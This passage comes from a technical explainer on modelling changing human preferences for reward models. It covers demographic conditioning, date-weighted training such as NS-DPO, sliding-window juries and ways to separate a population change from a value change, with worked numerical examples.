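None of the differences was statistically significant, nor were those for age, education and sexual orientation. The model already had an output layer for every rater, so the experiment tested whether knowing the rater's group improves predictions once the model has learned about the individual. Gordon and colleagues had run an easier test on the same dataset, comparing group information with no information about the rater, and found that group information reduced the error.

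In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3 8B on five rating tasks with 2,614 raters and 147,297 labels. One version received only the text, and the others also received the rater's demographic attributes, the rater's ID or both. They trained each version 30 times. On new texts rated by the same people, attributes improved the predictions in all five tasks. The ID improved them much more, and adding attributes to the ID made no substantial difference.

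The researchers then looked at which raters had benefited from the attributes. In the data on how intimate a tweet sounds, 16 raters were White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man aged 25 to 29 with a college degree, so his profile identifies him as surely as a rater number would. The gains were largest for raters with unique profiles like his and inconsistent for raters with common ones, because the model had mostly used the attributes to recognize individuals.

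*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reaches a different conclusion from the same toxicity dataset. They blame the 2023 result on the use of one attribute at a time and on the separate output layers, which are hard to train when most raters give only about 20 labels. Their model combines education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality and other attributes. It scored an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with a layer per rater and 0.486 for one given only the text.

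The criticism of the separate layers is reasonable, but the gain from attributes is probably smaller than it looks. The text-only model learned from majority votes, while the others learned from individual labels. When Zhang and Çöltekin switched the text encoder to RoBERTa, another standard model, the text-only score rose to 0.613 and the best score with attributes stayed at 0.645. Many raters also appeared in both the training and the test data, so detailed profiles could again have worked as IDs.

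DEM-MoE has the strongest results for using attributes. Xu and colleagues compared it with five other models: one that used only rater and item IDs, one that used only the text, a fine-tuned Llama that received attributes as text, a model with rater vectors but no attributes, and jury learning. They measured the average error in predicting individual ratings and broke it down by attribute.

| Dataset | DEM-MoE against the other five |
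|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | Lowest error for every attribute |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Lowest error for every attribute except race |
| Doctors' communication with patients | Lowest error for every attribute except gender, where it tied |
| Politeness of emails | Tied with the best for gender and education |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Higher error than Llama |

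According to Xu and colleagues, DEM-MoE does best when raters disagree a lot and their attributes predict their ratings. In the safety data, the attributes predicted little about the ratings, and the model routed nearly all raters to two of its experts.

DEM-MoE also has a vector for each rater, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of demographic attributes. On every dataset except toxicity, between 85% and 92% of raters appeared in both training and test data. Jury learning takes the same kinds of input, so DEM-MoE's advantage over it must come from the architecture, the training or the size (2.5 million trainable parameters against 0.5 million). Jury learning also did much worse than usual on toxicity, even though Gordon and colleagues developed it on those same comments, which suggests that this version was not well tuned.

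### Raters who do not

The evidence that demographic attributes help is weaker still for people who have given no labels. In a second set of experiments for *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues trained on some raters and tested on others. The gain from attributes was negligible in all five tasks. Some training sets had fewer than 200 raters, which is not many for learning how four attributes relate to judgments, but the sentiment task had 1,036 and its result was no better.

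Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) also tested on new raters in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They gave a language model all of a person's recorded attributes and measured how much better it predicted that person's answers. The gain was small and not statistically significant, except on OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion surveys in which political affiliation was a strong predictor. The other datasets with attributes had between 160 and 1,400 respondents, compared with about 10,000 in OpinionQA, so a modest effect would have been easier to miss in them.

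Sorensen and colleagues found that examples of a person's earlier ratings were more informative than demographic attributes. They also had a language model summarize each person's values from such examples and sorted raters into clusters by these summaries. The clusters predicted new ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size.

Raj used the PRISM dataset of chatbot preferences to test whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted the offsets and slopes in PEBS, which describe how each rater uses the scale. After a correction for testing many combinations, only the link between gender and the offset remained, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. Given Raj's estimate of the total variance and equal numbers of men and women, their average offsets would differ by about 3 points on the 100-point scale, while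 the typical spread within each gender would be about 11 points. This difference doesn't show which response men or women prefer, because a rater's offset cancels out when two of their ratings are compared.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to talk to chatbots adapted to them. Some of the chatbots had a prompt describing the participant, either by demographics alone or by demographics and a summary of past preferences. The two kinds of prompt gave similar results. Participants preferred a chatbot fine-tuned on everybody's PRISM labels, with no information about the person, to the prompted ones. This suggests that a description of the user is a poor substitute for preference data, but it doesn't show that demographics are useless, because the fine-tuned chatbot had extra training that the prompted ones lacked.

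### The ecological fallacy

These results are consistent with the many studies that find differences between demographic groups, because what is true of a group on average may not be true of each member. Assuming that it is true of each member is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) give the example of White raters, who are more likely on average to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, though this isn't true of every White rater.

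Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older raters each compare the two answers to the deposit question once. The cautious answer is preferred by 55% of the younger raters and 45% of the older ones. This gap is more than four times its standard error, so the two averages almost certainly differ. But a model that guesses each rater's choice from their age group is right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The variance between the groups is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and the total variance of the choices is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so age group explains 1% of the total. If we pick one younger and one older rater at random, the chance is 20% that the younger one prefers the direct answer and the older one the cautious answer, the opposite of their groups' majority choices.

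### Correcting an average with a weak predictor

Suppose that the younger raters supply 90% of the labels in round 1 and 10% in round 2, and that nobody changes their mind. The share that prefers the cautious answer falls from

$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.54$$

to 0.46, and the majority flips. A model that knows only the age groups predicts both figures correctly, although it is barely better than a coin toss for any one person. For every younger rater who dislikes the cautious answer there are others who like it, and in a large pool these individual errors cancel.

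With two groups, A and B, the change in the average is

$$\Delta \bar p = \Delta s_A\,(p_A - p_B),$$

where $\Delta s_A$ is the change in group A's share of the labels and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' rates. Here it is $-0.8 \times 0.10 = -0.08$. The amount of disagreement inside each group does not enter the formula. A test that scores predictions one rater at a time can therefore find no benefit from attributes that would still correct an average. Eckman and colleagues saw this pattern in their simulation with tweets. Orlikowski and colleagues likewise accept that group attributes can serve as base rates, even though they did not improve their model.

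The formula also limits how much drift a change in group shares can explain. Even if older raters replaced all the younger ones, the average would move by only 10 points. The 16-point fall in the original deposit example requires a wider gap between the two groups, which were 40 points apart in that example. A developer who finds only small differences between demographic groups can conclude that changes in their shares are not the main cause of a large drift.

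### New people in the same group

The correction works only if the new members of a group judge answers the way the old ones did. Suppose group A supplies 80% of the labels in both rounds. Its homeowners prefer the cautious answer 90% of the time and its renters prefer it 40% of the time, but the dataset doesn't record who owns a home. Between the rounds, the developer switches to a vendor that recruits in a city where most people rent.

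| | Homeowners in group A | Renters in group A | Group A's rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 60% | 40% | 70% | 62% |
| Round 2 | 20% | 80% | 50% | 46% |

This is a population change, since nobody has changed their mind. But a group-conditioned reward model fitted to each round separately would give the cautious answer a lead of 0.85 for group A in round 1 and none in round 2, just as it would if the original members had changed their views. Group weights can't help either, because group A's share has stayed at 80%.

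Sorensen and colleagues make the general point that demographic groupings leave out disagreement within a group. The more people in a group disagree, the more its average can move when its members change, and this can happen by chance in a small pool. Suppose the rates at which individual members of group A prefer cautious answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. If ten new members, drawn at random from the same population, replace the original ten, the group's average will typically move by about

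$$20 \times \sqrt{2/10} \approx 9 \text{ points},$$

however many labels each of them gives. With 1,000 members the figure is 0.9 points. In a pool like that of Bai and colleagues, where a few people supplied most of the data, a demographic group may have only a handful of members. A larger pool reduces this kind of chance movement but doesn't prevent the shift caused by the new vendor.

Recording home ownership would solve the problem in this example, but raters could still differ in ways the developer didn't think to record. Each added attribute also leaves fewer people with the same profile. In the doctor–patient data that Xu and colleagues collected, 589 raters had 478 different combinations of attributes. A profile that detailed is almost a rater ID, and reveals little about new people who don't share it. If the developer only wants to know whether group A has new members, the rater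 IDs would show that directly.

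## Collection date as an input, a weight or a window

Ordinary training also ignores the date in the row about the landlord's deposit, 12 March 2024. A time-conditioned reward model uses the date of each label, either as an input or to set the label's weight. Dates are easier to obtain than demographic attributes, because collection software usually records them and raters don't have to answer questions about themselves. The developer also knows when the finished system will be used, but seldom knows who will use it. However, the system will be used after every date in the training data, so the developer has to make an assumption about whether and how people's preferences have changed since the last collection round.

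### Date as an input

If the model takes the date $t$ along with the prompt and the response, the reward becomes $r(x,y,t)$ and the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P_t(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big).$$

Statisticians used such time-varying Bradley-Terry models for sports tournaments before Son and colleagues applied one to language models. To train one, the developer keeps the date in each row next to the chosen and rejected responses. The date has to affect some responses' rewards more than others, because an amount added equally to every reward would cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other, as a rater's offset does in PEBS.

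In the deposit example, a model with a date input can give the cautious response a lead of $+0.49$ in round 1 and $-0.16$ in round 2. This reproduces both rates, 62% and 46%, whereas the pooled reward model predicted 54% for both. To predict round 3, the developer has to choose a date to enter. Entering the date of round 2 gives 46% again. If the lead instead falls by the same amount again, it reaches $-0.81$ in round 3, and the predicted rate is 31%. Two rounds of data aren't enough to tell which prediction is better. A neural network given a date absent from its training data may follow neither rule.

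Recommender systems had this problem years before chatbots did. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how Google rebuilt its video recommender. Viewers like new videos, but a model trained on past viewing is biased toward the past. According to The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), Google gave the model the age of each training example as an input and set that age to zero when making predictions. An age of zero stands for the end of the training data, so the model predicts what people were watching most recently instead of an average over the whole period. This changed the predictions substantially. A developer could treat preference labels the same way, using each label's age as an input and setting it to zero during RLHF, which gives the 46% in the deposit example.

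Koren, in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), used dates in another way. The data were more than 100 million movie ratings, from one to five stars, that about 480,000 Netflix customers gave between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Koren's model predicts person $i$'s rating of movie $k$ on day $t$ as

$$\hat s_{ik}(t) = \mu + b_k(t) + b_i(t) + q_k^\top p_i(t).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average rating, $b_k(t)$ is how far above or below that average the movie is rated at time $t$, and $b_i(t)$ is how generously the person rates that day. The last term multiplies the movie's fixed traits $q_k$ by the person's current tastes $p_i(t)$, much as a rater's weights multiply reward bases. The movie's term changes about every ten weeks. The person's terms combine a constant, a gradual trend and a separate adjustment for each day the person rated something. The model includes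 the daily adjustment because a person's ratings on a single day tend to cluster around one value.

Without the taste term and without dates, the typical error was 0.9799 stars. It fell to 0.9771 when the movie terms could change over time, and to 0.9555 when people's generosity and their use of the scale could change too. Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from how people use stars, and most of that would make no difference to a comparison between responses, just as in PEBS. Drifting tastes can reverse a comparison, but Koren found them the hardest effect to capture, since they are spread over many factors and each person gives few ratings. Even so, the full model, which includes drifting tastes, did better with 20 factors and dates than with 200 factors and no dates.

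The daily adjustments have no values for future days, so Koren's model uses their defaults, such as zero for the offset. It makes no general attempt to forecast changes in taste, which *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* describes as seemingly too difficult with so little data per person. The dated terms still help because they absorb temporary effects in the old ratings. If someone gave unusually high ratings one evening, the model attributes them to that evening rather than to a lasting preference for those movies.

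A time input can predict much more when the same pattern recurs. *Learning to defer* is the problem of deciding whether an AI system should handle a case itself or hand it to a human expert. In the main experiments of *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the expert's accuracy changes over time and follows the same curve in testing as in training. The time step alone then predicts the expert's accuracy so well that feedback on recent decisions adds little. A rater who tires in a similar way during every session might fit this pattern. But calendar dates don't repeat, so a model that has learned the drift from 2022 to 2025 has no training examples from 2026.

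### Date as a weight

Son and colleagues avoid this problem by training a reward for the present only. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), assumes that a different reward applied at each past date but doesn't try to reconstruct those rewards. All labels train the reward for the current time step $T$, and older ones count for less:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i},T) - r(x_i,y_{r,i},T)\big).$$

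Label $i$ comes from time step $t_i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from step $T-1$, have a weight of 1. Labels from one step earlier have a weight of $\gamma$, those from the step before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary unweighted loss. NS-DPO is a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), so it computes the reward from how much more likely the trained language model is to give the response than the model it started from. The same weights would also work for an ordinary reward model.

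The choice of $\gamma$ is a compromise. The table assumes 100 time steps with the same number of labels in each. The effective sample is the number of equally weighted steps that would give an equally precise average. For weights $w$, it is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$.

| $\gamma$ | Weight of a label 50 steps older than the newest | Effective sample | Share of total weight on the last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
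| 1 (no discount) | 100% | 100 steps | 20% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 92 steps | 29% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 39 steps | 65% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 19 steps | 88% |

Suppose the two rounds of the deposit example are equally large and 50 steps apart. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the weighted rate is

$$\frac{0.077 \times 0.62 + 1 \times 0.46}{0.077 + 1} \approx 0.47,$$

close to the current 46%, and the direct response leads, as it should. If preferences had stayed the same throughout the 100 steps, the discount would have gained nothing, and the standard error of the estimate would be 1.6 times as large.

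#### A guarantee that depends on the total drift

Son and colleagues prove a bound on how much less reward the trained model earns, judged by current preferences, than the best model of its type. The loss comes from noise in the estimate and from labels that reflect past preferences. Discounting old labels more heavily reduces the second problem but makes the estimate noisier, because fewer labels count. The bound grows with the number of features that determine the reward and with the square root of the total drift, which is the distance the true parameters move over the whole period. It shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many in standard results for fixed preferences.

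The theorem also gives a formula for the discount,

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{d\,T}},$$

where $B$ is the limit on total drift and $d$ is the number of features. In one of their simulations, eight parameters stay still for 33 steps, turn through a right angle over the next 33, and then stay still again. The distance travelled is about 3.14, so the formula recommends a $\gamma$ of about 0.94. In practice, accuracy stayed above 80% for any value from 0.5 to 0.97.

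The theorem takes $B$ as given, but a real developer would not know it. The theorem also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that every time step supplies some labels. It allows both sudden and gradual changes, because only the total drift matters. But if preferences move by the same amount every month, the total drift grows in proportion to the number of labels, so collecting for longer does not shrink the bound.

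#### Experiments with simulated drift

In the simulation with eight parameters, ordinary DPO failed to learn the final preferences. NS-DPO succeeded, and so did a sliding window that used only recent labels. The window worked best at 33 steps, the length of the final stable period. A window of 10 steps ended up about as accurate but needed more training, and longer windows did worse because they included labels that contradicted the current ones. NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting than the sliding window was to its length.

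Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2 on three kinds of data. They simulated all the drift because no public dataset had a known change in preferences.

The first kind came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from many countries. For the first third of the period, the labels followed answers from the United States. During the middle third they gradually shifted to answers from a second country (Germany, Japan or Brazil), which they followed for the final third. On new questions labelled with the second country's answers, DPO correctly predicted about 55% of the preferences and NS-DPO more than 60%, a gap of nearly 10 percentage points.

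For the second, they labelled 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses with one existing reward model up to a certain step and another afterwards. They also varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed. When the switch came late and most labels were reversed, NS-DPO was up to 20 points more accurate than the methods without a discount, because the discount shifts weight to recent labels, as the table above shows. If the switch comes at step 81, only 20% of the labels reflect current preferences, but with $\gamma = 0.95$ they have 65% of the weight. If it came in the last 13 steps, the old labels would still outweigh the new ones. NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well when the two models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and also when there was no drift, so the lost precision evidently matters little with 10,000 labels.

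The third dataset replaced a reward for helpfulness with one for safety, either at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the labels followed helpfulness for the first third, a mixture that moved toward safety for the second third, and safety alone after that. NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points. For the sudden version, though, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from a formula that includes the date of the switch, which they knew because they had chosen it. A developer would have to guess the date, and a wrong guess would presumably reduce the gain.

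They also tested the date as an input in a variant called tDPO, which adds the time step to the text of each prompt and trains with the ordinary DPO loss. On the survey data, it was not meaningfully better than DPO without dates. The test was demanding because the model had to learn how opinions moved from about 100 labels per step, then apply this to new questions at a step absent from the training data. A number in a prompt is also a weak signal for a language model that can lower its loss in many other ways. The result is evidence against writing dates into prompts, but weaker evidence against a reward model with a numerical date input that the developer sets to the last training date, as YouTube did.

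The simulations also use the term "drift" loosely. Moving from American to Japanese answers replaces one population with another, while replacing a helpfulness reward with a safety reward is more like one rater adopting new priorities. NS-DPO handles both the same way. The change is unusually clear-cut in each case, since Son and colleagues chose survey answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 points and, in the harshest tests, reversed every label.

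### Tests on real dated labels

Discounting old ratings made predictions worse on the Netflix data, which has real dates. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* reports extensive experiments with weights that fall exponentially with age, the same form that NS-DPO uses. Predictions improved as the weights fell more slowly, and were best with no discount. People's tastes changed over the six years of ratings, but they still liked much of what they had liked before. Old ratings also helped the model learn which movies appeal to the same people, a pattern that lasts longer than any one person's taste.

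Several differences may explain why the two results disagree. In the simulations, an old label on a changed pair is wrong, whereas a Netflix rating from 2001 is usually still informative. Koren's models also have to estimate each person's tastes from an average of 208 ratings, so discounting old ratings soon leaves too few, while a pooled model can draw on thousands of recent labels. Finally, people on Netflix changed in many directions, and discounting works best for a large shift that most raters share. The Netflix result is therefore more reason for caution about discounting in rater-conditioned reward models than in pooled ones.

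Later work on drifting preferences still mostly simulates the drift. *PEARL* (2026) inverts the rewards of some simulated users, in one version gradually over three training epochs. *PREFER* (2026), on personalized summaries of product reviews, shifts a simulated user's interest from one aspect of the product to another. Nie, Guan and colleagues used real, dated labels in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a Meta report on the characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each batch of labels in late 2024, they trained a new reward model on all the labels collected so far, and they tested every model on every batch. The table gives the share of choices each model predicted correctly for raters who compared responses in finished conversations.

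| Trained on labels up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy falls sharply on the first batch that a model was not trained on. The September model correctly predicts only 57.2% of the choices from October, less than a month later. For raters who chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy on the later batches is between 50% and 51.3%, which is about chance.

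A change in the responses is a more likely explanation for this than a rapid change in preferences. Each batch contained output from newer versions of the chatbot, which was unlike anything in the September model's training data. In the last row, the December model is slightly better on the September labels than the September model was. If raters had come to dislike the kind of response they liked in September, a single reward would have had to lose accuracy on one batch to gain it on another. The questions that Meta asked its raters also changed during the project.

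The table doesn't rule out a change in preferences, however. If the newer chatbots have a recognizable style, a large reward model can infer from the text roughly when a pair was collected. It could then learn one set of preferences for September's style and another for December's without receiving any dates. Nie and colleagues did not report a version that gave old labels less weight. Their results show that a model can keep old labels at full weight and still predict new ones well, which agrees more with the Netflix finding than with the simulations.

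Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed the same people over time, so a change of raters can't explain their results. The 404 participants took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, each time comparing 60 pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and choosing who should receive the only available kidney. For participants who often changed their answers and whose apparent decision rules also shifted, models trained on their choices made more errors over time. That seems to support giving recent labels more weight.

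Whether discounting old labels would help depends on why the answers changed. Some participants appeared to take fewer factors into account in later sessions. If they had decided on reflection that only a few factors were relevant, their latest answers are the best guide to their values. But if they were getting bored, the first session is a better guide, and the discount would favour careless answers. Other participants simply varied at random, and for them the best estimate is an equally weighted average over all sessions. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection but not those due to fatigue or inattention. A single $\gamma$ for all labels applies the same discount whatever the cause of the change.

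### A window over raters

A window gives labels full weight for a fixed time and none afterwards. Very short windows can handle a rater whose standards drift from minute to minute. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people watch an AI agent act and score it continuously. The method assumes that a person's standards stay constant for about five seconds, and it compares the ten scores from that time with one another, producing 45 pairs. It treats scores that differ by less than 5% of the range as ties. It never compares a score from the first minute with one from the tenth, so a gradual change in the person's generosity cannot produce a false preference.

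Over months or years, the developer can apply the window to raters. Freedman (2026) proposes this in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* for AI systems that have to keep up with a society's values. The method combines the reward bases and juries that rater-conditioned models already use. The developer learns the bases once, from a large initial dataset, and then keeps them fixed. At each later time step, the developer recruits new raters, asks them a small selection of the original questions, and fits only their weights. The language model generates several candidate responses, each juror's modelled reward ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner from the rankings.

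Freedman's *sliding-window jury* consists of everyone recruited in the last $L$ time steps. When a new group joins, the oldest group leaves. This discards the old raters' weights but keeps what the model learned about the bases from their labels. The Netflix experiments suggest this is sensible, since old ratings there remained useful mainly for the patterns people share.

#### How far the jury can lag behind

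The jury should resemble the current population. Freedman represents each person by their weight vector, scaled to a length of 1 because doubling all of a juror's weights doesn't change how the juror ranks the candidates. The distance between two people ranges from 0, if they rank everything identically, to 2, if their preferences are exactly opposite. Freedman then measures the difference between the jury and the population by the *earth mover's distance* $W_1$, the smallest average distance the vectors would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

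Freedman assumes that the population moves by at most $\delta$ per time step and proves that

$$W_1(\text{jury},\text{population}) \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{LN}\sum_i \lVert \hat u_i - u_i \rVert}_{\text{estimation}} \;+\; \underbrace{W_1(\tilde\mu,\bar\mu)}_{\text{sampling}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{(L-1)\,\delta}{2}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

$N$ is the number of raters who join at each step. The estimation term is the average distance between a juror's fitted direction $\hat u_i$ and true direction $u_i$, and it falls when each rater answers more questions. The sampling term compares the jurors' true directions, $\tilde\mu$, with the average population over the window, $\bar\mu$, and depends on the jury's size and how the developer picks its members.

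The staleness term comes from the jurors' ages. With a window of six steps, the newest jurors joined in the current step and the oldest joined five steps ago. The average is 2.5 steps. If the population moves by at most 0.02 per step, jurors of average age can be out of date by

$$2.5 \times 0.02 = \frac{(6-1)\times 0.02}{2} = 0.05.$$

A shorter window makes the jury more current but also smaller. Freedman expects the sampling term to shrink very slowly as the jury grows, by roughly the fifth root of its size if there are six bases. Twice as many jurors would then reduce it by only 13%. Suppose it is 0.30 for a window of one step, and $\delta$ is again 0.02:

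| Window | Sampling | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 4 steps | 0.227 | 0.030 | 0.257 |
| 6 steps | 0.210 | 0.050 | 0.260 |
| 12 steps | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.293 |

With these invented figures, anything from four to six steps is about equally good. The developer would have to estimate $\delta$ from how much successive groups of raters differ. Some of that difference will be sampling error, so small groups make the population appear to change faster than it does.

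All the terms describe directions within the original bases. If people come to care about something that no basis measures, no set of weights can express it, and the bound does not include that error. In the deposit example, the only basis measures caution, so if raters in a later round started to prefer responses that cite the relevant law, the method would treat this as noise or as a change in their attitude to caution. Higashi's axes carried over from one pool of raters to another, but those pools were not generations apart.

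#### Juries from three centuries

Freedman had no labels from future populations, so she simulated past populations. The six bases were care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, which are the dimensions of a questionnaire psychologists use to compare moral outlooks. She set the mix of values in each period by hand. Three-quarters of the 16th-century raters were traditionalists, with high weights on authority and purity, and the rest were reformists. The 20th-century raters were split evenly between traditionalists and liberals, and 70% of the 21st-century raters were progressives, with negative weights on authority and purity.

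The simulated raters compared responses to six questions on subjects such as blasphemy and divorce. Freedman fitted each rater's weights to these comparisons and used them to predict the rater's preferences on three other questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The predicted order of two responses was right in 86% to 91% of cases, depending on the century. She then drew juries of 30 and had them vote under four rules.

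Juries from a single century chose the same response under all four rules in seven of nine cases. On gender equality, juries from the three centuries chose three different responses. With a jury drawn equally from all three periods, two of the rules usually chose the 16th century's favourite and the other two chose the 20th century's. No rule chose the 21st century's favourite most often. A window that reaches too far back can therefore blur the current majority's view and also make the outcome depend on the voting rule, which hardly matters when jurors have similar values.

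These results illustrate the procedure but do not show that it would work on real changes in values. Freedman built the simulated raters' preferences from the same six bases that the model used, so the model could always represent them. The experiments also did not simulate the sliding window, because each jury came from one century or from all three in equal parts. The claim that the window keeps up with gradual change therefore depends on the bound.

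The bound applies whatever causes the change. In an initially unanimous population, a movement of 0.05 could mean that everyone's direction has turned by about three degrees, or that 2.5% of people now hold the opposite preferences. Those 2.5% could be people who changed their minds or newcomers who replaced others. Freedman describes this model of drift as "intentionally agnostic" between the two. The procedure would not distinguish them in practice either, because it uses new raters at every step and doesn't require any rater to return.

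## Telling population change from value change

Freedman's jury works without knowing why preferences shifted, but a developer who wants to keep using old labels needs to know, because reweighting corrects only for a population change. A population change and a value change can also happen at once. Suppose that in round 2 of the deposit example, group A supplies 40% of the labels and group B 60%, and that group A's rate for the cautious response has also fallen, from 70% to 60%. Group B's rate is still 30%. The pooled rate is then

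$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.42,$$

which is 20 points below the 62% of round 1.

### Dividing the fall between the causes

The natural way to divide the 20 points is to change one thing at a time. If the shares change first, the pooled rate drops to 46%, so the population change accounts for 16 points and the value change for the other 4. If group A's rate changes first, the pooled rate drops to 54%, so the value change accounts for 8 points and the population change for 12.

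| Calculation | Population change | Value change |
|---|---|---|
| Shares first, then rates | 16 points | 4 points |
| Rates first, then shares | 12 points | 8 points |
| Midpoint | 14 points | 6 points |

The two orders give different results because a change of mind in group A has more effect when group A gives more of the labels. A 10-point fall in its rate lowers the pooled rate by 8 points when it gives 80% of the labels, and by 4 points when it gives 40%. Both figures are useful. The 4 points are the error that remains if the developer reweights the round 1 labels to the new mix, which gives 46%. The 8 points are how far the pooled rate would have fallen if the vendor had kept the old mix of raters.

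Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, see no general reason to prefer one order and mention averaging over all of them. With two causes, the average is the same as a method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for comparing death rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formulas. Let $s_{g1}$ and $s_{g2}$ be group $g$'s share of the labels in the two rounds, and $p_{g1}$ and $p_{g2}$ its rates. Then

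$$\text{population} = \sum_g \frac{p_{g1}+p_{g2}}{2}\,(s_{g2}-s_{g1}), \qquad \text{value} = \sum_g \frac{s_{g1}+s_{g2}}{2}\,(p_{g2}-p_{g1}).$$

In the example these come to

$$0.65 \times (-0.4) + 0.3 \times 0.4 = -0.14 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times (-0.1) + 0.4 \times 0 = -0.06.$$

Kitagawa also had a three-component version, which here would give $-16$ points for the shares, $-8$ for the rates and $+4$ for their interaction. The midpoint method splits the interaction equally between the shares and the rates by convention. A developer with a specific question, such as how far off the reweighted labels are, should use the order that answers it.

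The calculation needs only the shares and rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that researchers can therefore publish the figures without disclosing individual records. A vendor could do the same for its raters. The calculation is also different from finding which attributes predict people's answers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example of race, which may strongly predict who is poor but explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years.

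When there are many attributes, a developer may want to know which ones account for the value change. Quintero and colleagues show that two common machine-learning methods for this can go wrong. Suppose the preference for caution rises by one percentage point per year of age in both rounds, and the round 2 raters are five years older on average. Nobody's judgment has changed. But functional ANOVA, one of the two methods, measures the effect of age relative to each round's average age, so it would report a value change of $-5$ points connected with age and another of $+5$ points in the baseline. These cancel, so the overall split is still correct even though the explanation of it is wrong. Quintero and colleagues prove that a method avoids this error if its components don't depend on the mix of people.

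All these calculations count any fall in group A's rate as a value change, even when new members caused it, as with the homeowners and renters. To tell a change in membership from a change in values, the developer has to follow individual raters.

### When nobody works in both rounds

A reward model that follows individuals over time can have three parts:

$$r_{it}(x,y) = m(x,y) + a_i(x,y) + c_t(x,y).$$

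The common term $m$ is the same for everyone. The rater term $a_i$ is rater $i$'s lasting difference from the others, and the date term $c_t$ is a shift that all raters share in round $t$. A population change should appear in the rater terms, and a value change should appear in the date term.

This works only if some raters take part in more than one round. Suppose none do. Take any function $k(x,y)$, add it to the date term of round 2, and subtract it from the term of every round 2 rater:

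$$c_2' = c_2 + k, \qquad a_i' = a_i - k \quad \text{for every rater } i \text{ in round 2}.$$

The round 1 rewards stay as they were, since none of their terms has changed. In round 2, the reward is

$$m + (a_i - k) + (c_2 + k) = m + a_i + c_2,$$

exactly as before. Every label keeps its predicted probability, so the training loss is the same for every choice of $k$. More labels from the same raters don't help, because the argument applies to them as well.

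Group A's fall from 70% to 60%, for example, corresponds to a drop in the cautious response's lead from $+0.85$ to $+0.41$, a shift of $-0.44$. For simplicity, all members of group A who work in the same round have the same preferences in this example, and everyone in round 2 is new. The common term is 0.85, and the other round 1 terms are zero.

| Explanation | Date term in round 2 | Term of each new rater | Predicted rate for new raters | Predicted rate if a round 1 rater came back |
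|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value change | $-0.44$ | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Population change | 0 | $-0.44$ | 60% | 70% |
| Half of each | $-0.22$ | $-0.22$ | 60% | 65% |

The explanations agree on every label the developer has. They disagree only about a person who did not take part in round 2.

Training software will still return a single answer, and with shrinkage that answer comes from the penalty on large terms. Let $D$ be the total shift, $v$ the part that goes to the date term, and $N$ the number of new raters, each with enough labels to fix the sum of the two terms. If the developer assumes that rater terms typically have size $\tau_a$ and date terms size $\tau_c$, training minimizes

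$$\frac{N(D-v)^2}{\tau_a^2} + \frac{v^2}{\tau_c^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{v}{D} = \frac{N\tau_c^2}{N\tau_c^2+\tau_a^2}.$$

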